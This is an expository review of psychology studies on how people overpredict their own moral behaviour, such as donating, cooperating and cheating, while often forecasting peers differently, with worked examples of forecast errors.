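# Overestimating One's Own Moral Behavior While Predicting Others More Accurately

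## Self-forecasts, peer forecasts and what people actually do

When people imagine a situation that tests their morals, they often predict that they will behave better than they actually do. Their predictions about other people tend to be more accurate. The evidence for this pattern is strongest for generosity and cooperation. For cheating and obedience to authority, the pattern holds only partly, and in some cases it doesn't hold at all.

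People expect more moral conduct from themselves than from their peers. Psychologists call this simpler finding, which underlies the research here, the holier-than-thou effect. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013), a review of about twenty years of work on self-knowledge in Dunning's laboratory, gives donating to charity and voting as typical acts that people think they are much more likely to do than others are. The effect compares only forecasts, so it does not show whether either forecast is wrong, or which one.

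One person who expects to act better than most may well be right, but the members of a group can't all be right if, on average, they expect to act better than one another. Each member is also a peer of all the others, so if they judged correctly on average, their forecasts for themselves and for their peers would have the same average. If the two averages differ, at least one is wrong. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) notes that people may be too cynical about their peers and right about themselves, or too charitable to themselves and right about their peers. *I Eat Healthier Than You* (Sproesser, Kohlbrenner and colleagues, 2015) discusses the same problem in research on food choices and adds a third possibility, that people misjudge both.

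### What the gap can and cannot show

A self-forecast is a person's prediction of how they would act in a described situation, and a peer forecast is a prediction of how other people from the same group would act there. The behavior rate, A, is the percentage of people who do the act when the situation is real. If S is the average self-forecast and P is the average peer forecast, both in percent, then self-error is S − A and peer error is P − A. A positive error means that forecasters expected more good conduct than occurred if the act is good, or more bad conduct than occurred if the act is bad, such as cheating.

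The holier-than-thou gap for a good act is S − P, and simple algebra ties it to the two errors:

S − P = (S − A) − (P − A)

The behavior rate cancels on the right-hand side, so a survey that collects only S and P shows the difference between the two errors but not either error on its own.

Suppose a teacher asks 100 students whether they would give up a Saturday morning to clear litter from a park. Eighty say that they would. Asked about the others, the students guess on average that 50 in 100 would come. The gap is 30 points. Saturday could then turn out in either of these ways:

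| What happens | S | P | A | Self-error | Peer error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 students come | 80 | 50 | 50 | +30 | 0 | 30 |
| 80 students come | 80 | 50 | 80 | 0 | −30 | 30 |

If 50 students come, they predicted their classmates' behavior accurately but overestimated their own, whereas a turnout of 80 would mean they were right about themselves and underestimated their classmates. The survey answers are the same in both cases, so asking more questions about self and others would not distinguish them.

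If 65 students came to the park instead, the self-error would be +15 and the peer error −15, so the two forecasts would be equally far off. If only 30 came, the errors would be +50 and +20, meaning the students had overestimated everyone, but their peers by less. If 95 came, the errors would be −15 and −45, and the self-forecast would be more accurate, though still too low. Whenever S is above P, the peer forecast is more accurate exactly when A is below the midpoint between them, which is 65 here. "People predict others more accurately" is therefore a claim about where A lies, and it can be true even when the peer forecast is far off.

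Both errors use the same A, even though one forecast concerns the self and the other concerns other people. Sproesser and colleagues explain that the peers are the same individuals as the selves, so the average conduct of the two is equal. They also note that a large self-error shows that people forecast their own conduct badly, not that they have a rosy view of how they already behave. Someone could describe their past conduct accurately and still be wrong about what they will do next.

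### Neighboring ideas

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average person on a desirable quality. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, describe it as strongest for moral qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness. Psychologists dispute its causes, partly because Moore and Small (2007) found that people place themselves below average on difficult tasks. Such ratings are hard to check because "fair" and "honest" don't name a specific behavior whose rate can be measured. Two people can each be right to think themselves fairer than most if one is thinking of paying debts and the other of hearing out both sides of a quarrel. Asking people whether they will turn up at a park on Saturday leaves much less room for different interpretations.

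Forecasts also avoid a statistical problem with asking people how they compare with the average. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, point out that most people can be above the mean when a distribution is skewed, though most can never be above the median. If nine people give ten dollars each and a tenth gives nothing, the mean gift is nine dollars and nine of the ten people give more than that. But accurate forecasts of their own gifts would average nine dollars, and so would accurate forecasts of what the others give on average, so skew alone cannot create a gap between S and P.

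General overconfidence is a wider subject, which Moore and Healy divide into overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high relative to others, and being too sure of one's beliefs. Much of that research concerns how well people perform, while the holier-than-thou effect concerns what they would choose to do. The effect also differs from hypocrisy, which means professing a standard without intending to keep it, because a person with a large self-error may sincerely believe their forecast.

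### Finding the behavior rate

To measure A, researchers have to stage the situation or wait for it to arise, as with an election. In the design that Dunning describes, they describe the situation to one group and ask each person for a self-forecast and a peer forecast. A comparable group, which makes no forecasts, faces the actual situation, and the researchers count how many people do the act. They use that count to get A for both errors.

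The forecasters and the people who act must be comparable for S − A to measure only people's error about themselves. If the forecasters are psychology students and the people who act are passers-by, S − A also includes any difference between the two groups. Random assignment from a single pool removes this difference on average. The peers in the question must also come from that pool, since an accurate forecast about "the average person" may still miss the rate among undergraduates.

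With 100 people in the real situation and a true rate near 50 percent, the observed rate will fall within about 10 points of the true rate 19 times out of 20. A self-error of 30 points is well outside that range, but a peer error of 5 points could be due entirely to chance. Both errors also depend on the same estimate of A. If the observed rate is 5 points too low, self-error and peer error both look 5 points higher than they should, and the gap between them doesn't change. An observed rate that is too low by chance therefore tends to make peer forecasts look more accurate than self-forecasts.

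Stating a forecast can change what people later do, which is a problem for the simpler method of asking people for a forecast and then watching the same people. Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, summarize the 1980 study by the psychologist S. J. Sherman that made this plain. Sherman asked people to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 percent said yes. When they were later asked to do it, 31 percent of the whole group agreed, compared with 4 percent of people who had made no prediction.

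By those figures, the self-forecasts were off by 45 points compared with the behavior of people who had predicted nothing, but by only 18 compared with the forecasters' own later behavior. Testing the forecasts only against the forecasters' own behavior would therefore have missed more than half of the error in Sherman's case. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. In *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988) suggest that people predict the good act because they want to look good, and may later recall the prediction and use it as a guide.

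Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 published tests and found that asking people what they intend or expect to do has a small effect on their behavior, averaging 0.24 standard deviations, or 0.15 after a correction for unpublished null results. By the usual conversion, this would raise the share of people who do something from 50 percent to about 61 percent, or to about 57 percent with the correction. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), whose own review reached a different conclusion, argue that the case for using such questions to improve public health is limited.

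Wood and colleagues found a larger effect when the question asked for a prediction (0.29) than when it asked for an intention (0.12), and a larger one in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17). The effect also shrank as the delay between question and act grew. A laboratory study that asks for a forecast and presents the real situation a few minutes later is therefore highly prone to it. The effect was also stronger for acts that other people approve of, and indistinguishable from zero for risky or undesirable ones. So having the same people forecast and act would hide self-error most when the act is generous, and probably less when it is disreputable.

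### The right level and the right people

When one group forecasts and another acts, researchers can compare the average forecast with average behavior, but they cannot check whether the people who predicted the most moral behavior for themselves would have behaved most morally. Forecasts can be accurate in one of these ways without being accurate in the other.

Level accuracy is how close the average forecast comes to the behavior rate. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate those who will act from those who will not. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect relation and 0 is none. A forecaster who knows nothing about the individuals may still know the base rate, the frequency of the act in the group, such as last year's turnout at the park. In this invented table, five students state how likely they are to come, and a stranger who knows only that 40 percent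 usually come gives a forecast for each of them.

| Student | Self-forecast | Stranger's forecast | Came? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 95% | 40% | Yes |
| Ben | 90% | 40% | Yes |
| Chloe | 85% | 40% | No |
| Dev | 70% | 40% | No |
| Elin | 60% | 40% | No |
| Average | 80% | 40% | 40% |

The students' forecasts are 40 points too high on average, so their level accuracy is terrible. But both students who came had given higher forecasts than all three who stayed away, and the correlation between forecast and conduct is about 0.78. The stranger gets the level exactly right but doesn't discriminate between students at all, having given the same forecast for everyone. Subtracting 40 points from each self-forecast would correct the level and leave the correlation unchanged, because shifting every forecast by the same amount doesn't affect a correlation.

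In the separate-groups design, the finding that people forecast their peers better than themselves concerns only the average level of behavior. People could still know a great deal about how they differ from one another. *Flawed Self-Assessment* (Dunning, Heath and Suls, 2004) distinguishes two failings. Self-views are only weakly to modestly related to actual behavior and performance, and people also overrate themselves. Dunning considers the defense that people who say they will vote may overstate their chances and still be much likelier to vote than people who say they will stay home. He finds this plausible but reports that peers who know a few facts about a person do about as well by that measure too. Testing the defense requires following the same people from forecast to act, with the risk that making the forecast changes what they do.

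## Forecasts of giving and cooperating

Epley and Dunning tested whether people overrate themselves or underrate their peers by measuring both what students predicted and what they did. The students, all from Cornell University, had chances to buy flowers for charity, cooperate in a game, give away part of their pay, and take on an unpleasant task to spare someone else. They consistently overestimated their own generosity. Their forecasts for peers were more accurate, though how accurate varied between experiments.

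### Flowers, a game and five dollars

A reposted ABC News story, *science behind holier than thou* (2010), describes a study of a daffodil sale that volunteers ran for the American Cancer Society. About a month before the sale, the researchers asked some 250 students whether they would buy a daffodil and how many of their peers would. After the sale, they returned to the same classroom and asked the students whether they had bought one. According to Dunning, 83 percent had predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and they had expected 56 percent of their peers to do so, but only 43 percent did.

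The students' predictions were therefore off by 40 percentage points for themselves and 13 for their peers. They still expected about 30 percent more of their peers to buy than did. With 250 people, chance alone would rarely move the observed rate by more than 6 points, so the students seem to have overrated each other. Benedict Carey wrote in a news article that peer predictions in experiments of this kind tend to be "dead-on accurate", which overstates their accuracy in the daffodil study.

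Both errors may be larger than measured. Carey notes that the buyers were the same students who had made the forecasts, and forecasting may itself have led some of them to buy, though the five weeks between question and sale probably weakened that effect. Some students may also have said they bought a daffodil when they hadn't. Either problem would push the observed 43 percent above the rate among students who had not been questioned.

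The game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them, without knowing what the other will choose. The sums vary between experiments, but the payoffs always have the same order. These are typical:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get $3 | You get $0 |
| You betray | You get $5 | You get $1 |

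Betraying pays better whatever the partner does. But two players who reason this way get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. With these payoffs, a player who expects 64 percent of partners to cooperate would earn an average of $1.92 by cooperating and $3.56 by betraying. Cooperating therefore costs the player an average of $1.64 and benefits a stranger.

Epley and Dunning's students expected 64 percent of their peers to cooperate, and 61 percent did, but 84 percent predicted that they themselves would cooperate. Their predictions were off by 23 points for themselves and only 3 for their peers. It would take about a thousand players to distinguish a 3-point error from zero. The game doesn't test generosity alone, because a player who would happily cooperate with a cooperator may betray for fear of being the only one to cooperate.

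In the next experiment, students earned $5 for taking part in a study. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt reports the results in *The Faults of Others* (2006). One group imagined hearing a charity appeal after the study and predicted, on average, that they would donate $2.44 and that others would donate $1.83. Epley and Dunning then ran the study again with a real appeal, and students gave an average of $1.53. These students had made no forecasts, so no earlier promise could have influenced them.

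However, the experiment had very few donors. The real gifts totaled $19.89 and would have totaled $31.72 if the students had been as generous as they forecast, according to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001). Dividing each total by the corresponding average gives 13 people. If individual gifts had a standard deviation of $1.50, which is plausible for gifts between nothing and $5, the average of 13 gifts would have a margin of error of about 90 cents either way. The error in students' forecasts of their own gifts was about that large, and the error in their forecasts of their peers' gifts was a third of it, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that people predict their peers accurately.

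| Situation | Self-forecast | Peer forecast | What students did | Self-error | Peer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | +40 points | +13 points |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% | +23 points | +3 points |
| Donating from a $5 fee | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 | +$0.91 | +$0.30 |

The students greatly overestimated their own moral behavior, while their predictions about peers were only slightly too high. Because all three predictions about peers erred in this direction, cynicism about others can't explain the holier-than-thou effect here.

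### Sparing a child

In another experiment, students could either do an onerous, time-consuming task themselves or assign it to someone else and take an easier one. For some students the other person was a fellow student, and for others it was a 10-year-old girl, who would presumably have struggled with the task.

Many students predicted that they would take the hard task, particularly if the alternative was to leave it to the girl. But most students who faced the real choice took the easy task, Cornell University News Service reports, and they did so just as often when the hard task went to the girl. Epley said that "the only thing they were responding to was self-interest."

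The students made two mistakes. They overestimated how often they would do the decent thing, as they had with the daffodils, and they expected the child's presence to change their behavior, which it did not. Subtracting a fixed amount from every self-forecast would correct the first mistake but not the second. Epley's remark slightly overstates the result, since self-interest could have been the strongest motive without being the only one. A few students who were moved by the girl's age would be hard to detect in a small experiment.

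### How the questions shape the errors

The flower sale and the game both compare the percentage of students who said yes with the percentage who acted. This can produce a self-error even when nobody has misjudged anything. Suppose 100 players each correctly think they have a 60 percent chance of cooperating. All 100 could reasonably say yes when asked whether they will cooperate, and then 60 would do it, making the self-error 40 points. Peer forecasts don't have this problem because people give them as percentages.

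Rounding of this kind could account for much of the error in the prisoner's dilemma. The 84 percent who said they would cooperate might have had a 70 percent chance of doing so on average, and the other 16 percent a 14 percent chance. That would produce the 61 percent cooperation rate that Epley and Dunning observed, without any self-flattery.

This explanation is much less convincing for the flower sale. If each of the 83 percent who said yes had correctly judged that they were more likely than not to buy a daffodil, at least 41.5 percent of the class would have bought one, even if nobody who said no did. The actual figure was 43 percent, so nearly all of the students who said yes would have had to be almost undecided, which is hard to believe of so many people. The donation experiment largely avoids the problem because students forecast an amount of money for themselves as well as for others,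 but unfortunately it had very few donors.

Peer forecasts are sensitive to wording in a different way. In *Predicting Persons' Versus a Person's Goodness*, Critcher and Dunning (2013) compared forecasts of what percentage of people would do something with forecasts of how likely one randomly chosen person would be to do it. The answers should match, because if 48 percent of students are honest, a student picked at random has a 48 percent chance of being honest.

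In a pilot study, 91 Yale undergraduates read about a supposed survey of more than 41,000 students and estimated the students' academic honesty over the previous 30 days. Those asked about the whole group estimated that 48 percent had been honest, while those asked about a single student, known only by the initials LB, gave a 62 percent chance. Across six studies, Critcher and Dunning found that people expect more selfless behavior from a random individual than from the population the individual belongs to. They argue that people think about conscience when they picture one person, and about social norms and pressures when they picture a crowd.

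Epley and Dunning asked students what percentage of their peers would buy a daffodil or cooperate in the game, a wording that draws lower forecasts than asking about one random student. If asking about one student had raised the forecasts by 14 points, as in the pilot study, the errors about peers would have been 27 points for the daffodils and 17 for the game. These would still be smaller than the students' errors about themselves, which were 40 and 23 points, but the gap would be much narrower. The claim that people predict others well is therefore less robust than the claim that they predict others better than themselves.

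### Children on Mallorca and other cultural comparisons

Students at one American university may not be typical of people elsewhere. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, looked for the same errors in people from different cultures. Psychologists call a culture individualist if it emphasizes autonomy and personal choice, and collectivist if it emphasizes social roles, mutual dependence and group harmony.

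One set of three studies covered redistributing a reward, donating money and avoiding rude behavior. In all three, people from individualist cultures overestimated how well they would behave. People from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate about themselves, and both groups were roughly right about their peers.

Dunning describes a test with children at a summer school on the Spanish island of Mallorca. Researchers asked the children how many candies they would give to other children if asked, and how many the other children would give on average. A week later, the children received a real request. Those from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave many fewer candies than they had forecast, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave as many as they had forecast, on average. Both groups predicted their peers accurately.

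These results suggest that overestimating oneself is less universal than predicting others fairly well, since the peer forecasts were fairly accurate in both groups and the self-forecasts in only one. It is harder to say that the Spanish children knew themselves better, because they may only have been more generous. If every child had predicted giving five candies because five seemed a respectable number, and the Spanish children then gave five while the British children gave two, the Spanish children's forecasts would have been more accurate only because they gave more.

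The same children made the forecasts and gave the candies, so the Spanish children's forecasts may also have been accurate because those children felt more bound by what they had said.

Comparing countries also can't isolate the effect of individualism, because researchers can't randomly assign children a nationality. British and Spanish children at a school on Mallorca may differ in language, family income, distance from home and how well they know the other pupils, and any of these could affect how freely they share candy. Testing more children from the same few countries would make the averages more precise but would not remove these differences. Spain is also collectivist only in comparison with countries like Britain, since Dunning counts Western Europe as individualist in general.

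If "other children" meant everyone in the mixed school, the correct forecast for a child's peers was the school average, while the correct forecast for the Spanish children themselves was the Spanish average. A group that gives more than the rest can therefore accurately predict more giving for itself than for others.

In a fourth study, Balcetis and colleagues addressed part of this problem by comparing individualists and collectivists from the same cultural group. The collectivists again predicted their own behavior more accurately, which nationality and language can't explain. Other traits still might, since people who value group harmony could also be more modest or more anxious to keep their word, and either would reduce the error in their predictions about themselves.

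### Evidence from outside one laboratory

Dunning worked on every experiment described so far, and apart from the children on Mallorca, the known participants were mostly American university students. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes three later studies by Balcetis and Dunning. In one, students could donate part of their participation fee after funny or boring videos had put them in a good or bad mood. These studies extend the finding to new conditions, but they are not independent checks on it, because Dunning worked on them too. A team with no stake in the result might word the questions differently or choose situations in which people know themselves better.

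Other experiments have studied generosity without asking for forecasts. Haidt describes some by Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, who let students decide whether they or an unseen partner would get a task that could earn raffle tickets for a prize, while the other person got nothing. Batson told each student that most people thought flipping a coin was the fairest way to decide, and left the student alone with a coin. About half flipped it. Whether or not they flipped, 90 percent of students took the better task for themselves, though a fair coin would have given it to only about half of those who flipped.

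Some weeks before Batson's experiment, the students had filled in questionnaires about their morals. Those who reported the most concern for others and for social responsibility were more likely to flip the coin, but no more likely to give their partner the good task.

In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay examined the same question with far more people, and outside the university. They recruited 827 people for one study and 825 for another through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and registered their methods in advance. Participants rated how well ten moral traits, such as "honest" and "manipulative", described them and the average person. The researchers calculated how morally superior each participant felt from the difference between the two sets of ratings, after subtracting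 the part of that difference that could be justified.

Participants in the first study played a trust game. One player received 20 cents and could send any amount of it to a second player. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the second player could return any amount. In the other study, one player received 30 cents and decided how much to share with someone who had nothing. Feeling morally superior was unrelated to how much people sent, returned or shared. The correlation with the amounts sent in the trust game was 0.02, and the study was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.15 four times out of five.

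On average, people kept about two-thirds of the 30 cents, and those who thought themselves unusually moral kept about as much as everyone else. This makes it harder to defend the holier-than-thou effect by arguing that the people who feel most superior really are more generous. But these studies don't test whether people mispredict their own behavior, because participants rated their own honesty and didn't forecast how many cents they would share. A few cents also may not have tempted people much.

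Trust games also provide a counterexample to the accurate peer forecasts. Tappin and McKay cite work by Detlef Fetchenhauer and Dunning himself showing that people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The proposed reason is that people learn about only some of their mistakes. Someone who trusts a stranger and loses money learns that they were too trusting, but someone who refuses to trust never finds out whether the stranger would have paid them back. The peer error for repaying trust is therefore negative, although it was almost zero for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and positive for buying daffodils.

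## Forecasts of cheating and lying

In the best-known experiment on cheating, people cheated less than they had predicted, whereas in most of the experiments on generosity they behaved worse than they had forecast. Psychologists call this overprediction of one's own cheating the moral forecasting error. It appears reliably on one kind of test but not on another. People also tend to overestimate how much others will cheat, usually by a larger margin.

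### A math test with a glitch

Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, gave University of Toronto students 15 sums, each a tedious string of additions and subtractions. Anyone who got at least 10 right would earn $5. A supposed software glitch displayed the answer whenever a student pressed the space bar, and the students believed that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it.

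The researchers randomly assigned 67 students to three groups. One group took the test with the glitch. Another looked at the same sums one by one and said whether they would reveal each answer if they were taking the test. A third group took the test without the glitch, so the researchers could see how much stress the arithmetic caused on its own.

Students who took the test with the glitch looked up an average of 0.96 answers, whereas the forecasters had predicted they would look up 4.82 themselves. On average, the forecasters overestimated their own cheating by nearly 4 of the 15 sums.

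These two groups contained only 39 people, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.3 sums. The forecasts also varied much more than the behavior, with a standard deviation of 5.3 sums compared with 1.7. Nobody can look up fewer than zero answers, so some students must have expected to look up many, while others probably expected to look up few or none. A minority who expected to cheat freely may be much of the reason the average forecast was so pessimistic.

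A wish to look good can't explain why students forecast too much cheating, because it would have led them to forecast less. The yes-or-no questions can't explain it either, because a student with a 30 percent chance of peeking at each sum could reasonably answer no to all 15, which would make the forecasts too low. Forecasters in a pilot study answered a single question about how many times they would cheat, and their forecasts were again too high.

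### Emotion as an explanation

Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould suspected that real temptation causes feelings, such as guilt, that people barely experience when they imagine being tempted. All the students wore sensors, and an experimenter falsely told them that the recording had stopped. The researchers compared each student's readings during the task with their readings at rest.

| Average change from rest | Could cheat | Forecast only | Could not cheat |
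|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ejection period, in milliseconds (a drop means a stronger heartbeat) | −9.50 | −2.40 | −2.42 |
| Respiratory sinus arrhythmia (variation in heart rate with breathing) | +0.36 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Skin conductance responses (bursts of sweat on the palm) | +2.33 | +0.20 | +1.26 |

Students who could cheat differed from the forecasters on all three measures. On the two heart measures, they also differed from students who took the same test without the glitch, so the arithmetic alone can't explain those readings. *Why we might be more moral than we think* (Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould, 2012), a later article for trial lawyers, describes the students who could cheat as more aroused than those who could not, but the difference in sweating between these two groups was not statistically significant.

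The researchers then estimated how much of the difference between forecast and actual cheating the bodily changes could account for. Heart-rate variation and sweating together accounted for a statistically significant part of it, as did heart-rate variation alone. But the estimate for the two together ranged from 0.45 to 11.89 sums, and the whole difference in that analysis was 5.59 sums, so the bodily changes could account for anywhere from less than a tenth of the difference to all of it.

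The changes are also hard to interpret. Heart-rate variation reflects activity in the part of the nervous system that calms the body, so "arousal" only loosely describes an increase in it. A strong feeling might lead a student to resist cheating, or the effort of resisting might produce the feeling. *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*, a follow-up by Teper, Tullett and colleagues, again found that forecasters predicted more cheating than occurred, and examined whether people fail to anticipate how they will feel.

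The emotional explanation can also fit the experiments on generosity. Teper and colleagues suggest that feelings sometimes encourage moral behavior and sometimes undermine it, so people who overlook their feelings could either overestimate or underestimate how morally they will act. But the explanation doesn't predict the direction of the error unless researchers know beforehand which feelings a situation will provoke.

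### Repeating the test with thousands of people

Bø and Sjåstad (2024) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the moral forecasting error*, a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected their data. They gave the math test online to 1,839 people from the general population of Canada, where the original experiment took place. Forecast cheating exceeded actual cheating by 0.69 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 1,381 Americans, the difference was 0.72.

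The original difference was 0.98 standard deviations, so the error was somewhat smaller in the new experiments but still clearly present. These experiments took place online, so the error doesn't require a laboratory, an experimenter in the room or electrodes on the skin. Bø and Sjåstad also tried to correct the forecasts in the American experiment, but their intervention had practically no effect (0.01 standard deviations).

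The Canadian experiment also included a different test of honesty, called the mind game. Martuza (2024), in *Essays in Moral Decisions*, his doctoral dissertation, describes a typical version:

1. The player guesses how a die will land and keeps the guess in mind.
2. The player rolls the die and sees the result.
3. The player reports whether the guess was right, and earns a bonus for saying yes.

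Only the player knows what the guess was, so nobody else can ever identify a lie.

In the mind game, the moral forecasting error disappeared. Bø and Sjåstad report a phi coefficient (a correlation between two yes-or-no variables) of 0.03 for the difference between forecast and behavior. With groups of equal size, that corresponds to a difference of at most 3 percentage points. Luck makes errors harder to see because some players win honestly. If players have an even chance of guessing right, a 10-point error about how many would lie after a wrong guess changes the number of claimed wins by only 5 points. Even allowing for this, the error was small.

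In *Cheating in mind games*, Jiang (2013) found that changing the order of the game's steps changed how much people cheated, although nobody could enforce the order. Forecasts that are accurate for one version of the game may therefore be wrong for another.

### Why the test might matter

The two tests differ in several ways, any of which could explain the different results. For example, people taking the math test may have doubted the promise of secrecy, while forecasters believed it. A computer can easily record key presses, and the researchers were in fact counting them. The mind game leaves nothing to record, so suspicion is much less likely to reduce cheating there.

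The math test also offers an honest way to earn the money. Someone who predicts that they will look up the answers may find the sums manageable, or start solving them and carry on. They would then have misjudged the arithmetic as much as their own morals. In the mind game, by contrast, a player who has guessed wrong can get the bonus only by lying.

Teper and colleagues also note that situations differ in whether the moral or the immoral choice requires action. On the math test, students had to press a key to cheat and could stay honest by doing nothing. Strong feelings may make people freeze, which would reduce cheating on this test but also heroism in an emergency. If people generally overestimate how often they will act, they should predict that they will donate more often, and cheat more often on this test, than they actually do.

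Some evidence supports the idea that action matters. ScienceBlog's *Why do people behave badly?* describes two studies in which Teper and Inzlicht found that people were more likely to cheat when it required no explicit action. The University of Toronto reports that people also found it harder to refuse to help by clicking "no" than to avoid the request by clicking "continue". However, inaction can't explain all the errors about generosity, because Epley and Dunning's students also overestimated how often they would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where players must choose one option or the other.

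The size of the reward could matter too. Teper and colleagues think that a prize of $100 instead of $5 might well have reversed the error, because excitement about the money would overpower guilt, but they didn't test this. Larger rewards don't tempt everyone. *The science of honesty* (Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a significant fraction of people refused to tell a single lie for €150. That experiment is about how people behave, though, and their forecasts could still be wrong in either direction.

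### Counting lies without catching liars

To check people's forecasts of how much others lie, researchers need to know how many people lied. They can estimate this from reported dice rolls without identifying individual liars. In an early version of this method, Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) asked people to roll a die in private and report the number. They paid one to five Swiss francs for the numbers one to five, and nothing for a six. An honest group should report each number about a sixth of the time, so a shortage of sixes indicates lying, though any particular person who reports a five may be telling the truth.

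The same reasoning works for the mind game. Let *p* be the chance of guessing right, *r* the share of players who claim to have done so, and *L* the share of wrong guessers who lie. If nobody who guessed right denies it, then:

r = p + (1 − p) × L

Solving for the liars gives:

L = (r − p) / (1 − p)

In one of Martuza's dissertation experiments, players tried to guess the exact number on a six-sided die, so their chance of guessing right (*p*) was 16.7 percent. In the group that played before making any forecasts, 41.8 percent claimed to have guessed right. Out of every 100 players, about 17 should have won by luck, leaving about 25 false claims. About 83 players would have guessed wrong and had a reason to lie, so about 30 percent of them did. A claimed win was more likely false than true, but we can't tell which players lied.

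Before playing, a separate group predicted that 49.3 percent of participants would falsely claim a correct guess, 24 points above the 25 percent who did. Some forecasters may have been thinking only of people who had guessed wrong. Of those people, 30 percent falsely claimed a correct guess, so the forecast was still 19 points too high. With about 290 players, chance could have shifted the observed rate of claimed wins by about 6 points, far too little to explain either error.

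### How cynical people are about others

In *Beliefs versus Reality*, Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad (2026) combined 31 comparisons of this general kind from 11 of their own experiments, with 8,126 responses in total. On average, people overestimated others' dishonesty by 13.6 percentage points, or 0.61 standard deviations. Among the participants, 63.5 percent overestimated it by at least 5 points, and 25.4 percent underestimated it. The researchers analyzed their whole research program, which protects the average from the common problem of unpublished null results.

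*New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 285 professional managers were even more cynical. They predicted that 55 percent of people would lie in the die game, 25 points above the actual rate. All participants in this research lived in the United States and took part online. But *Stronger Conspiracy Beliefs Are Associated With a Stronger Tendency to Act Dishonestly* (Alper, Toribio-Flórez and colleagues) also found that people tended to overestimate others' dishonesty, in samples from Turkey, Canada and South Africa. *From belief to deceit* (Mason, Wiley and Ames) found similar pessimism among negotiators.

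Some of this apparent cynicism may be uncertainty. People who have no idea how many others lie may guess near the middle of the scale, which is too high when fewer than half of people lie. If the true rate were 30 percent, someone guessing at random between 0 and 100 would overestimate it by at least 5 points about 65 percent of the time. Martuza and colleagues found a similar figure, 63.5 percent, although the true rate varied across their comparisons.

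Two experiments with American voters in Martuza's dissertation fit this explanation. In one, players could lie to earn more at another voter's expense. About 47 percent lied when the victim belonged to their own party, and people's forecasts about members of their own party were only 1.1 points too high. In the other, a lie earned money for someone else and nothing for the liar. Lying was much rarer, but forecasts changed far less than behavior did, and those about people's own party were 25.8 points too high.

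Uncertainty can't explain all of these errors, however. In the experiment on lying for personal gain, Democrats were almost exactly right about other Democrats but overestimated Republicans' dishonesty by about 16 points. They couldn't see one group's private thoughts any better than the other's, so their opinion of Republicans must have affected the forecast. In many of the experiments, Martuza also offered bonuses for the most accurate forecasts, which gave people a reason to take the question seriously.

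The wording of the questions may also have made forecasts more cynical. The researchers asked what percentage of participants, or how many out of 100, would lie. Critcher and Dunning found that people judge a group more harshly than one random member of it, so asking about a single player might produce less cynical forecasts.

### When people expect too much honesty

People can also overestimate honesty. Martuza summarizes an international experiment by Cohn and colleagues, who measured how often people returned lost wallets. Members of the public overestimated the return rate for wallets with no money or some money, and underestimated it for wallets with more. Professional economists also overestimated it for wallets with no money or some money.

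Returning a wallet takes effort, while keeping it may take none, so the result resembles the experiments on generosity more than the math test, where the dishonest choice took effort. The experiment is good evidence that forecasts of others' honesty can be too optimistic, but it doesn't show whether people are too optimistic about themselves. The forecasters also hadn't faced the situation, unlike most forecasters in Martuza's experiments.

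Batson's coin experiment may bear on whether people overestimate their own moral behavior, but it can't measure that error because he didn't ask students to predict what they would do. Some may have flipped the coin only to appear fair, without expecting to follow the result.

People's self-descriptions can help identify who will cheat, even when average forecasts are wrong. *Self-reported ethical risk taking tendencies predict actual dishonesty* (Zimerman, Shalvi and Bereby-Meyer, 2014) compared people's answers to a questionnaire with their behavior in a private coin-tossing game. Those who reported a greater willingness to take ethical risks were more dishonest in the game. By contrast, Tappin and McKay found that feeling morally superior was unrelated to generosity. Admitting to specific misconduct may be more informative than rating oneself as honest.

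### Why people still feel more honest than others

In both of Bø and Sjåstad's experiments, participants predicted that they would cheat much less than others would. The holier-than-thou effect therefore exists for cheating as well as for generosity, but different errors cause it in each case.

| Situation | Self-forecast | Peer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | Far too generous | Somewhat too generous |
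| Cheating on the math test | Too dishonest | Even more dishonest |
| Lying in the mind game | About right on average | Usually too dishonest |

On the math test, people cheated less than they predicted they would, and they predicted that their peers would cheat more than they themselves would. Their forecasts were therefore more accurate for themselves than for their peers, the reverse of what happened with the daffodils. If they had correctly predicted how little they would cheat, the gap between their forecasts for themselves and for their peers would have been wider.

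For the mind game, the self-forecasts come from Bø and Sjåstad and most of the evidence on peers comes from Martuza and colleagues, so the comparison combines different samples and versions of the game. But people's forecasts of their own cheating were about right, and they usually overestimated cheating by their peers, so most of the gap between the two forecasts must come from cynicism about others. Sjåstad worked on both projects, and a single independent experiment that measured both forecasts and actual cheating would be more convincing.

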